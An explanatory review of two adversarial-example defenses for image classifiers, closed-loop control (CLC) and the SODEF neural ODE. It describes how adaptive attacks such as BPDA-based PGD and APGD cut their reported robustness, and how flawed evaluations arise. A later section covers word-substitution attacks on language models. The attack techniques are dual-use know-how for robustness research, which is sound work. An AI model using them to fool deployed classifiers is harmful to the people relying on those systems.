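# Closed-loop control and neural ODE defenses against adversarial examples

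## Neural networks as dynamical systems, and how a defense is attacked

Closed-loop control (CLC) and SODEF are two methods for protecting image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but which a neural network misclassifies. Both methods treat the classifier as a dynamical system, a state that evolves under a rule, and try to damp the change before it reaches the output. CLC, from *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-Loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2021), adds corrections to the internal states of a trained network and recomputes them for each image. SODEF, from *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021), passes the network's features through an ordinary differential equation (ODE) whose solutions should settle at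 stable resting points.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked both defenses in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. CLC kept only 5.6% accuracy, and SODEF did slightly worse than the network it was meant to strengthen.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change they allow. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each pixel value separately, while an ℓ2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. Most of the experiments here use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. The usual ℓ∞ budget there is 8/255, which lets each of an image's 3,072 pixel values change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which is tighter in one sense, because changing every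 value by the full 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7.

For a classifier f, an image x with correct label y, and a loss L that measures how wrong the output is, the quantity of interest is the worst-case loss inside the budget, averaged over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, subtracting this average from 1 gives the robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for networks of realistic size, so an attack searches for a good δ and may miss the best one. Any robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower it.

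Adversarial examples can lie very close to the original image. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07, a seventh of the usual ℓ2 budget. High confidence is therefore not evidence of robustness. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and fits it to the resulting examples.

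### Layers as time steps

A deep network transforms an image in stages. Write x₀ for the image and x_t for the numbers that enter layer t. Then

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,\theta_t),\qquad t=0,\dots,T-1,$$

where θ_t stands for the layer's weights and the last state, x_T, determines the class. With t read as time, the network is a dynamical system and the image is its initial condition.

In a residual network, a very common design, each layer adds something to its input instead of replacing it: x_{t+1} = x_t + f(x_t, θ_t). This is the same arithmetic as Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer, in which one repeatedly takes a short step in the direction that the equation prescribes. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, took the limit of ever more layers and ever smaller steps:

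$$\frac{dx(t)}{dt}=f\big(x(t),t,\theta\big).$$

A neural ODE is a layer that solves this equation starting from its input and returns the solution at some later time T. A standard numerical solver evaluates f as often as needed to bring its estimated error below a chosen tolerance, so the number of evaluations, the closest equivalent of depth, can differ between inputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a neural ODE had a test error of 0.42%, against 0.41% for a residual network with almost three times as many parameters. "Neural Ordinary Differential Equations" showed how to compute gradients by solving a second equation backwards in time. These include the gradient with respect to the starting state, which an attacker can use to craft adversarial examples.

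*Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) bounds the distance between a residual network's states and the solution of the corresponding ODE. The bound does not shrink to zero with depth unless the layers change smoothly from one to the next, so a theorem about the ODE may not hold for the residual network. SODEF avoids this problem by using an actual ODE layer.

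In this view, an adversarial perturbation is a small change in the initial condition, from x₀ to x₀ + δ. To first order, each layer multiplies the deviation by its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. Modest stretching in each layer compounds over many layers, and the attacker looks for a direction in which it compounds toward a wrong class. Random noise rarely points in such a direction. Haber and Ruthotto (2017) warned in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* that forward propagation could drastically amplify small deviations in the data, and Chen, Li and Zhang build on the same idea that a vulnerable network is an unstable system.

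### Stability and convergence

*Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) defines a stable system as one in which a small change in the input leads to a small change in the final result. For an ODE whose weights vary slowly over time, Haber and Ruthotto require that no eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian of f have a positive real part. For a residual network with step size h, the matching condition is |1 + hλ| ≤ 1.

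Their toy example illustrates the condition by passing two-dimensional points through three networks. Each network has ten identical layers and a step size of 0.1, and only the weight matrix differs between networks. Near the origin the networks are almost linear, and each layer scales a deviation along an eigenvector by a factor of |1 + hλ|.

| Eigenvalues | Factor per layer | Factor after ten layers | What happens to the points |
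|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1.2 | 6.2 | They fly apart |
| −2 and −2 | 0.8 | 0.11 | They all shrink toward the origin |
| i and −i | 1.005 | 1.05 | They rotate and keep their distances, nearly |

The underlying ODE is stable in the second and third cases, but only in the second do the states converge to an equilibrium, a point where f is zero and the state stops moving. The distinction matters for a defense because stability alone does not shrink a perturbation. Kang and colleagues point to an ODE that leaves every state where it started. This system is stable because nothing grows, but the perturbation reaches the classifier at full size. Convergence would remove the perturbation, but the second network also removes every other difference between the points, including those that distinguish the classes.

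A defense that relies on convergence therefore needs several equilibria, with different classes flowing to different ones. The perturbed state must also start inside the right region of attraction, the set of states that end up at a given equilibrium. Kang and colleagues call an equilibrium Lyapunov-stable if all eigenvalues of its Jacobian have negative real parts, a property that textbooks call asymptotic stability. This guarantees that all states in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium converge to it, but it doesn't determine the neighbourhood's size, which matters most against an attacker with a fixed budget.

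### Open and closed loops

An open-loop controller sets its actions in advance, like a heater on a timer. A closed-loop controller measures the system's current state and responds to it, like a thermostat. Chen, Li and Zhang classify ordinary training as open-loop control because the weights act as control settings that are chosen once, during training, and then used for every later image. Adversarial training chooses better weights but is still open-loop. They object that fixed weights suit the data they were trained on, whereas perturbed images come from a different distribution.

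To close the loop they give each layer an extra input:

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,\theta_t,u_t),\qquad u_t=\pi_t(x_t).$$

Here π_t is a rule that turns the current state into a correction u_t. An ordinary network is the special case where u_t is always zero. SODEF has no such controller. Its weights stay fixed after training, and the flow of its differential equation is supposed to pull a disturbed state back.

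### Why defenses that compute at test time are hard to test

Croce and colleagues call a model static if its inputs and parameters are fixed when it classifies. An adaptive test-time defense instead runs an iterative computation on each input. Some of these defenses clean up the image first, and others adjust the model's parameters or internal states. CLC, which optimizes its corrections by gradient descent, belongs to the second group. Croce and colleagues also put SODEF there because it computes its ODE layer with an iterative solver.

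These defenses are appealing because they respond after the attacker has chosen an input. But the response follows a rule, and under the usual white-box threat model the attacker knows the parameters and the procedure and can simulate the response in advance. In practice, often only the difficulty of this simulation protects the defense. Gradients can vanish or explode on their way back through many iterations, and some steps have no useful derivative. Inference is also slow. Croce and colleagues found that SODEF took twice as long as its underlying network, CLC 59 times as long, and the slowest defense they examined 518 times as long. Attacks that need hundreds of model evaluations per image then become so slow that evaluators are tempted to stop early.

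The rules of RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, exclude defenses that use optimization loops, although its CIFAR-10 table includes an entry for SODEF. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) attributes the exclusion to the fact that such defenses have frequently been broken by adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense.

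### The attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack. It starts at or near the original image and repeatedly moves in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(k)}),y\big)\Big).$$

The step size is α, and Π moves the result back inside the budget and the valid pixel range. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single such step. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically, and evaluators often run it with several loss functions.

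AutoAttack combines four attacks into a standard test that needs no tuning. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) lists them as two variants of APGD, a targeted version of FAB, and Square. Square is a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients. AutoAttack's designers built it for static models, so a good score is much weaker evidence that an adaptive defense is robust.

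In a transfer attack, the attacker computes perturbations on one model and tries them on another. The static network underneath the defense is the obvious choice for the first model because it has clean gradients. When AutoAttack fails to fool the first model, it returns the unperturbed image by default, so an evaluator who transfers its output is partly testing the defense on unperturbed images. Croce and colleagues advise transferring the failed perturbations instead, since an image that nearly fooled one model may well fool the other.

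Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker estimate gradients through a defense that contains a step that is hard to differentiate. The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass, then replaces that step with a simple function on the backward pass. The replacement is often the identity function, which passes the gradient through unchanged. The resulting gradient is inexact, but it only has to point roughly in a direction that increases the attacker's objective.

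All of this is a response to gradient masking, also known as obfuscated gradients. A defense masks gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Standard attacks then fail, so the defense looks robust until someone searches for those examples another way.

### Signs of a faulty test

An iterative attack like PGD can do everything a one-step attack like FGSM can and then keep improving, so a result where FGSM beats PGD is evidence that the test was flawed. Croce and colleagues noticed this pattern in the published evaluation of one purification defense, and their own attack cut its robust accuracy from a reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

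Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks either, because they use less information. If they do, the gradients are probably misleading. Another defense in the same study had a reported robust accuracy of 79.2%, but an attack that uses only the predicted label reduced it to 66.6%, the same as for the undefended network.

Accuracy should also fall steeply as ε grows. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give these identical images the same label, so its true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. If measured accuracy stays nearly flat as ε approaches 0.5, the attack is failing.

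### What static models achieve

In April 2026, the best static model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained this very large network adversarially in 2024 with 300 million synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. The leaderboard's ordinarily trained network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack.

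*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher figure, 75.28%, for the most robust model, which is the same network with an add-on called MeanSparse. That figure comes from AutoAttack alone. Under APGD with BPDA, the model's accuracy drops to 73.10%, so the add-on's apparent gain of 1.6 points is actually a loss of 0.6.

Improving on the top leaderboard results now takes a great deal of computation. Brau and colleagues report that training the leading model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Using a scaling law fitted to such models, they estimate that reaching the plateau, at roughly 90% robust accuracy, would take on the order of 10³⁰. CLC and SODEF had lower accuracy to match when they appeared, since the strongest 2021 entry on the leaderboard, also a static network, stands at 66.56%.

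## Closed-loop control of hidden states

A controller normally compares a system with a reference, such as the planned course of an aircraft. A classifier that receives a new image has no reference, because neither the correct label nor the unperturbed original is available. Chen and colleagues therefore use the region that clean data usually occupy as the reference. They assume that real data fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all possible images, called the manifold (this is the manifold hypothesis). They also assume that adversarial perturbations mostly push states off the manifold, so CLC tries to push them back onto it.

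### Measuring how far a state has strayed

The designer first runs 5,000 clean training images through the finished network and records the states at five places: the input, the output of the initial layer and the outputs of the three residual blocks. The designer then fits an embedding function E_t at each place, which compresses a state and reconstructs it.

The linear version uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the recorded states vary most. E_t keeps the part of a state along those directions and discards the rest. The nonlinear version mostly uses small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input from a compressed code. In both versions, the reconstruction error is small for states that resemble clean data and larger for others.

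CLC adds up these errors over the layers, together with a penalty on large corrections:

$$J=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\|\mathcal{E}_t(x_t)-x_t\|_2^2+u_t^{\top}R\,u_t\Big).$$

The matrix R sets the weight of the penalty. Control problems usually have a terminal loss too, which here would compare the network's output with the correct label. CLC sets it to zero because the label is unknown. J therefore does not depend on the class, so a sequence of states can have a low loss and still lead to the wrong answer.

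### Solving for the corrections

Dynamic programming could in principle produce a rule π_t that gives the best correction for every possible state. It would have to cover a space with thousands of dimensions, which is out of reach. Chen and colleagues instead use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical result that gives conditions the best corrections for one starting point must satisfy. Write L_t for the layer's term in J. The conditions use an auxiliary vector p_t, called the co-state, and a function called the Hamiltonian:

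$$H_t=p_{t+1}^{\top}f(x_t,\theta_t,u_t)-L_t(x_t,u_t).$$

The algorithm sets all corrections to zero and then repeats three steps:

1. Run the image forward through the network with the current corrections, recording the states.
2. Set p_T = 0 and work backward through the layers with $p_t=(\partial f/\partial x_t)^{\top}p_{t+1}-\partial L_t/\partial x_t$.
3. Move every u_t a short way in the direction that increases H_t, which is $(\partial f/\partial u_t)^{\top}p_{t+1}-\partial L_t/\partial u_t$.

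This procedure is gradient descent on J, using ordinary backpropagation to update the corrections u_t instead of the weights. Unrolling the second step shows that p_t is minus the gradient of the remaining loss, from layer t onward, with respect to x_t. By the chain rule, the direction in the third step is then −∂J/∂u_t, so raising the Hamiltonian lowers J. Each round takes about as much computation as a training step on the same image. Chen and colleagues use the Adam optimizer and report the best result from 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 rounds.

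The result is a list of corrections for one image rather than a feedback rule. Chen and colleagues note that the maximum principle gives an open-loop solution for a given starting point, which the defense must compute again for every new input. The loop is closed only in the sense that the corrections depend on the states the image produces.

### What the theorem covers

The theory treats a simplified network with linear layers, x_{t+1} = θ_t(x_t + u_t), whose clean states lie exactly in the PCA subspace. It also replaces the joint optimization with a greedy controller, which picks the best correction at each layer without looking ahead. That controller minimizes

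$$\tfrac12\|Q_t(x_t+u_t)\|_2^2+\tfrac{c}{2}\|u_t\|_2^2,$$

where Q_t keeps only the part of a state outside the subspace and c is the price of control. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the controller leaves the part inside the subspace alone and multiplies the part outside by α = c/(1+c).

Now split the perturbation z into a part z∥ inside the data subspace and a part z⊥ perpendicular to it. If every layer is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects states without stretching them, the squared distance between the corrected state and the clean one is

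$$\|\bar{x}_t-x_t\|_2^2=\alpha^{2t}\|z_\perp\|_2^2+\|z_\parallel\|_2^2.$$

If c = 0.25, then α = 0.2. For a perturbation with ‖z⊥‖² = 0.9 and ‖z∥‖² = 0.1, the error after three layers is 0.2⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1, or about 0.10, compared with 1 without control. The first layer alone reduces the error to 0.136. If the whole perturbation lies inside the subspace, the error stays at 1 regardless of the number of layers or the value of c.

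The theorem therefore offers protection only against off-manifold changes. When the layers are not orthogonal, the upper bound also grows with the squared norm of the product of the weight matrices, and the controller does not oppose stretching inside the subspace. A smaller subspace would leave the attacker fewer directions to use, but it would also discard more of the information the classifier needs.

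Chen and colleagues tested an attack that searches within the manifold at the input, and they report that linear CLC raised accuracy from 1% to 78% at a budget of 8/255. They attribute this to imperfections in the learned manifolds, which make a perturbation that is invisible at the input visible deeper in the network. In one batch, the off-subspace difference was 0 at the input and between 0.01 and 0.06 at the four later positions. This reasonably explains why the attack failed, but the attack searched for blind spots only at the input. An attacker who also knows the later embedding functions can take them into account.

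The paper's comparisons also suggest that the theorem doesn't explain the measured gains. Under PGD at 2/255, applying the greedy correction at each layer, which is the controller the theorem covers, gave 4% accuracy, while the jointly optimized corrections gave 50%.

### The reported results

The main experiment used a 20-layer residual network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Linear CLC lowered its clean accuracy from 92% to 88%. The table gives accuracy under attack, in percent, without and with linear CLC. CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which in its usual form looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction.

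| Attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21 → 56 | 11 → 40 | 8 → 20 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0 → 50 | 0 → 31 | 0 → 11 |
| CW | 8 → 75 | 0 → 75 | 0 → 76 |

The autoencoders did no better than PCA under PGD at the smallest budget and much worse at the largest, where they reached 2%.

CLC gave only a small benefit to a network already adversarially trained with PGD. At 8/255, it raised accuracy under PGD from 40% to 46% but lowered clean accuracy from 83% to 80%. At 2/255, it lowered accuracy under PGD from 74% to 73%.

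The CW row should have been a warning, because accuracy did not fall as the attack budget grew. The attack probably stopped as soon as it had fooled the undefended network, leaving the image just across the decision boundary, so a larger budget made no difference. Even a crude correction could push such an image back. PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has flipped, which would explain why its examples were harder to correct.

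Both explanations depend on how the test worked. Croce and colleagues, who reproduced it, describe the original evaluation as non-adaptive because it generated attacks against the underlying network and then transferred them to the defended one. The table therefore measures how well CLC repairs attacks made against the network without CLC.

### An attack on the whole defense

Croce and colleagues concentrated on the strongest PGD result, the 50% at 2/255, because 11% at the usual budget was already uncompetitive. They trained their own 20-layer network and fitted the PCA embeddings with the published code. Their version of the defense had 89.1% clean accuracy and kept 34.5% under transferred PGD, somewhat below the published figure. (Their summary table lists 34.5% as the reported accuracy, but it comes from this reproduction.)

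They then aimed the attack at the defended model. Write s(x, u*(x)) for the class scores, where u*(x) is the set of corrections that the defense computes for image x. The exact gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{ds}{dx}=\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial s}{\partial u}\,\frac{du^*}{dx}.$$

The last factor is difficult to compute because it requires differentiating through the whole inner optimization. Croce and colleagues applied BPDA by dropping that factor. At each step, their attack runs the real defense to obtain the corrections u*, holds them fixed, and differentiates only the final forward pass. This works because CLC only adds the corrections to the network's states, so the final pass remains differentiable. The gradient doesn't account for how the next small step will change the corrections, but the attack recomputes them after each step and so keeps adjusting to the defense's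 actual response.

With this gradient, the same 20-step PGD attack reduced accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%. APGD with 100 iterations reduced it to 5.6%, compared with 0% for the static model. The defense therefore gains 5.6 points at a quarter of the usual perturbation budget, and inference takes 59 times as long. Each prediction took five forward and four backward passes, which explains only part of the slowdown. Croce and colleagues note that such timings also depend on the implementation.

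Chen and colleagues had considered an informed attacker in an appendix and concluded that the attack would be extremely costly. Their white-box attacker knows the network and all the embedding functions. They define a perturbation as dangerous if it produces zero reconstruction error at every layer, so that the controller finds nothing to correct:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\mathcal{E}_t(x_{\epsilon,t})-x_{\epsilon,t}\|_2^2=0.$$

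They argue that gradient-based attacks cannot guarantee a perfect solution to this equation, and that searching for one backward through the layers on a grid would take too long.

It is a mistake to treat this condition as necessary for a successful attack. The attacker only needs the final label to be wrong, which can happen when the controller makes nonzero corrections. Even clean images would generally violate the condition, because a truncated PCA does not reconstruct them exactly. Croce and colleagues also answer a second argument, which they attribute to the paper, that the gradients of the inner optimization are too hard to calculate. Their own result shows that an attacker can approximate these gradients.

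Their re-evaluation has limits. The original paper and its code disagreed on some hyperparameters and omitted others, so Croce and colleagues searched for a configuration that roughly matched the published accuracies. They chose five iterations, no penalty on the corrections, and a learning rate that they give as 0.005 in the main text and 0.001 in the appendix. They also tested only a normally trained network, because no trained models were public and adversarial training takes a lot of compute. They therefore did not test the modest gain from 40% to 46%.

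### The self-healing successor

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022) returned to the question of adversarially trained networks in the journal-length sequel, *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*. The term "self-healing" comes from chip design, where it describes circuits that measure their own performance and adjust themselves after manufacture.

The sequel adds correct classification to the embedding functions' training objective, alongside faithful reconstruction, and uses a single set of functions for five different networks. The solver starts from the greedy corrections E_t(x_t) − x_t instead of zero. It updates each layer's correction ten times during a backward pass, so three full rounds suffice.

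A new error bound for nonlinear networks adds a term proportional to the square of the perturbation's size and holds only for sufficiently small perturbations. The part of the perturbation along the manifold still remains. A separate argument concerns the margin, the distance from the data to the decision boundary. Suppose the data lie in an r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space and a linear classifier has a randomly oriented boundary. The ratio of the straight-line margin to the margin measured within the subspace is then at most √(r/d) on average, or 0.1 if the subspace has a hundredth of the dimensions. Projecting every input onto the subspace would force an attacker to cover the longer distance within it.

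This claim is stronger than any in the first paper because it concerns the true decision boundary of the defended model. Chen and colleagues observe that the seemingly adaptive process amounts to a classifier with its own deterministic boundary. If that boundary lies farther away, even an attacker who knows all about the controller should find the model harder to fool.

The headline experiments don't test this. They use what the paper calls an oblivious setting, in which the attacker has full access to the original network but no information about the controller. AutoAttack's ℓ∞ budget was 8/255:

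| Network | Training | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0% | 63.89% |
| Wide ResNet-28-8 | Ordinary | 0% | 75.39% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 48.72% | 66.61% |
| Wide ResNet-28-8 | Adversarial | 48.13% | 64.44% |

The controlled wide network probably reaches 75.39% without adversarial training because perturbations computed on a normally trained network are fragile and easy to remove. Taken at face value, the result would mean that adversarial training is harmful, since the controlled network does 11 points worse with it. The 75.39% would also beat the best static model on RobustBench in April 2026.

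AutoAttack's default behavior creates another problem for the adversarially trained networks, because it returns the original image unless the attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 82.39% clean accuracy, and the attack succeeded in this way on only about 34% of the images. If the evaluation used the default, the controlled model received the other 66% unperturbed.

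### Extensions to fairness and language models

The dissertation *Self-Healing Robust and Fair Neural Networks via Optimal Control* takes the same control-theoretic approach to both robustness and fairness. It comes from the University of California, Santa Barbara, where Chen and Zhang developed CLC, and deals in part with networks that perform worse for underrepresented demographic groups.

*PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to language models and removes the computationally heavy optimization. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three signals that a common type of industrial controller combines. Here the signals are the current hidden state, the running sum of past states and the difference between successive states, each with its own linear subspace fitted to clean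 data. CLC corresponds to the proportional part alone.

If the layers are orthogonal matrices and the three subspaces are mutually orthogonal, the optimal correction has a closed formula. It shrinks the unwanted part of each state by a factor that can be calculated in advance, and it takes little more computation than an ordinary forward pass. Real language models don't satisfy these assumptions, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The error formula has the same form as before, except that α now varies by layer. With the numbers from the earlier example, it again gives about 0.10, because the correction doesn't change the part inside the subspace.

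Unlike CLC, this is a true feedback rule, fixed in advance and applied to any incoming state. It is also much easier to attack directly, because a fixed linear step between layers has a simple gradient.

The experiments used two collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The attacks replaced words or characters while trying to preserve the meaning. On SNLI the controller, with only its proportional and derivative parts active, changed the accuracy of OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, as follows:

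| Attack | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.24% | 88.69% |
| A2T | 49.15% | 63.28% |
| PSO | 48.00% | 60.06% |
| TextBugger | 17.57% | 41.79% |
| TextFooler | 16.64% | 44.70% |

Across the smaller models in the study, the average gain was nearly 10% after standard training and about 5% after adversarial training.

The stated threat model specifies how the attacker may change the text, but not whether the attacker can query the model with the controller in place. These attacks use a model's outputs or gradients to choose substitutions. If they used the uncontrolled model, the gains are no better established than CLC's 34.5% under transferred PGD, which fell to 9.5% when the same attack took the controller into account.

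## SODEF: a neural ODE with stable equilibria

CLC searches for new corrections every time it classifies an image, whereas Kang and colleagues shape SODEF's differential equation in advance, during training.

### From features to class scores

An image x first passes through a feature extractor h, usually a convolutional network without its last layer, which turns it into a vector of n numbers. These features are the starting state of a neural ODE:

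$$z(0)=h(x),\qquad \frac{dz(t)}{dt}=f\big(z(t)\big).$$

A numerical solver integrates the equation up to time T, typically 5. A final linear layer then takes the inner product of z(T) with one vector for each class, and the model predicts the class with the largest product.

Kang and colleagues choose the class vectors before training and place them as far apart as possible, so that the equilibria of different classes should end up far apart too. Geometry limits how far apart L unit vectors can be. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

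$$0\le\Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|_2^2=L+\sum_{i\neq j}v_i^{\top}v_j.$$

The last sum has L(L−1) terms, each the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Their average is therefore at least 1/(1−L), and in the best arrangement every pair has this cosine. For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, which gives an angle of about 96°, only about 6° more than between perpendicular vectors. For 100 classes the difference is less than one degree.

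### Making clean features attract their neighbours

Training aims to turn the features of clean images into stable equilibria. Write A for the Jacobian of f at the features of a clean image. Three constraints apply there:

- f is close to zero, so the clean features hardly move.
- Every diagonal entry of A is negative, so each feature damps its own deviation.
- A is strictly diagonally dominant. In each row, the diagonal entry is larger in absolute value than all the other entries together, so the influence of other features cannot overwhelm the damping.

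The two conditions on A save the designer from computing eigenvalues. By the Levy–Desplanques theorem, a strictly diagonally dominant matrix is invertible. If λ is an eigenvalue of A, then A − λI is not invertible, so dominance must fail in at least one of its rows:

$$|A_{ii}-\lambda|\le\sum_{j\neq i}|A_{ij}|<|A_{ii}|.$$

The eigenvalue therefore lies inside a circle around the negative number A_ii that does not reach zero, and its real part must be negative.

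Take the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\0.5&-1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows satisfy the condition, since 2 > 1 and 1.5 > 0.5. The eigenvalues are −1 and −2.5. A deviation of (3, 0) from the equilibrium is the sum of (1, 1), which shrinks as e^(−t), and (2, −1), which shrinks as e^(−2.5t). By T = 5, the slower part has shrunk to about 0.7% of its initial size and the faster part has practically vanished. The remaining deviation is roughly (0.007, 0.007).

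A negative eigenvalue is not enough by itself, because the solver stops at a finite time. With an eigenvalue of −0.01, 95% of the deviation would remain at T = 5.

The training loss turns the constraints into penalties. For N clean training images with features z_k and labels y_k, it is

$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(V^{\top}z_k(T),y_k\big)+\alpha_1\|f(z_k)\|_2+\alpha_2 e^{\sum_i A_{ii}}+\alpha_3 e^{\sum_i\left(-|A_{ii}|+\sum_{j\neq i}|A_{ij}|\right)}\Big].$$

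Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, the columns of V are the class vectors, and α₁, α₂ and α₃ weight the penalties. The exponentials keep the two Jacobian terms from dominating, because once a sum is well below zero, lowering it further hardly changes the loss.

### Where the argument stops

Lemma 3 of the SODEF paper shows that if the features are continuously distributed, so that they fill some region of the feature space, they cannot all be stable equilibria. A stable equilibrium attracts nearby points, so those points cannot be equilibria themselves. If f were zero throughout the region, its Jacobian and all the Jacobian's eigenvalues would also be zero there. Kang and colleagues therefore settle for features that lie near stable equilibria, and they require the constraints to hold only on average.

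A low average loss can include failures. The published loss also sums over the rows of A before applying the exponential, so a row that is dominant by a wide margin can offset one that is not dominant. For example, the matrix with rows (−6, 3) and (3, −1) has negative diagonal entries, and the sum in its dominance penalty is −1, which counts as satisfactory under the loss. But the second row is not dominant, and one eigenvalue is about +0.4, so some deviations grow.

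Even if every constraint held exactly, the size of the region of attraction would remain open. A one-dimensional equation makes this concrete:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=-\frac{(z-1)(z+1)(z-b)}{1-b},\qquad -1<b<1.$$

Suppose the stable equilibria at 1 and −1 represent two classes. The derivative of the right-hand side at z = 1 is −2 for every b, so the constraints are met equally well whatever the value of b. But the boundary between the two regions of attraction is at b. If b = 0 and an attacker moves the state from 1 to 0.8, the state flows back to 1. If b = 0.9, the same perturbed state flows to −1, and the small error becomes a confident misclassification.

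The stability argument also applies to changes in the features, while the attacker changes pixels. If the region of attraction extends a distance r around the clean features and the extractor can amplify a change by up to a factor of K, the argument covers only pixel changes smaller than r/K. With r = 1 and K = 20, this limit is 0.05 in ℓ2 norm, a tenth of the usual budget. If the extractor maps a perturbed image of a cat to the features of a dog, no later layer can correct the error.

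Li, Zou and Liu, in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System*, make a similar objection: when the extracted features are wrong, the state converges to wrong features. Their remedy, ASODE, applies a time-dependent ODE directly to the image, which removes the dependence on the extractor but still faces the obstacle in Lemma 3. Their theorem assumes that every clean image is an asymptotically stable equilibrium, and they define the set of clean images to contain a small ball around each member. Every image in such a ball would have to stay where it is and also converge to the ball's centre.

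Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, object that SODEF attaches an equilibrium to each training image, whereas a defense needs a region of attraction for each class. If two attracting points are a distance d apart, the midpoint belongs to at most one of their regions, so at least one region extends no further than d/2 toward the other point. This is harmless when both points belong to the same class, since either one gives the right label, but near the border between classes it limits how large a perturbation the flow can undo.

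### The reported accuracy

The main CIFAR-10 test started from a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. Kang and colleagues froze this network, used it as the feature extractor and trained SODEF on top. They report the following accuracies, in percent, at the usual budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2):

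| Attack | TRADES, ℓ∞ | With SODEF, ℓ∞ | TRADES, ℓ2 | With SODEF, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48 | 85.18 | 85.48 | 85.18 |
| Square | 59.12 | 62.21 | 72.65 | 76.02 |
| FAB, targeted | 54.18 | 82.92 | 60.31 | 83.15 |
| APGD, targeted | 53.70 | 64.15 | 59.22 | 68.55 |
| APGD, cross-entropy loss | 56.08 | 70.90 | 61.74 | 74.35 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 53.69 | 57.76 | 59.42 | 67.75 |

The gains of 4 and 8 points under AutoAttack come with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the ℓ∞ columns contain warning signs. Square, which uses no gradients, is the weakest attack on the TRADES network but the strongest single attack on SODEF. FAB lowers the TRADES network's accuracy by 31 points and SODEF's by only 2.

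The combined result is also suspicious. On the TRADES network, running all four attacks lowers accuracy by only 0.01 points more than the best single attack does, because the attacks mostly succeed on the same images. On SODEF, the difference is 4.45 points. Each attack must therefore have missed many adversarial examples that another one found, and a better attack would probably find more.

A separate experiment used a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the usual budget. SODEF kept 55.59% accuracy under PGD, but perturbations transferred from another model reduced it to 34%. This too suggests that SODEF's gradients mislead direct attacks.

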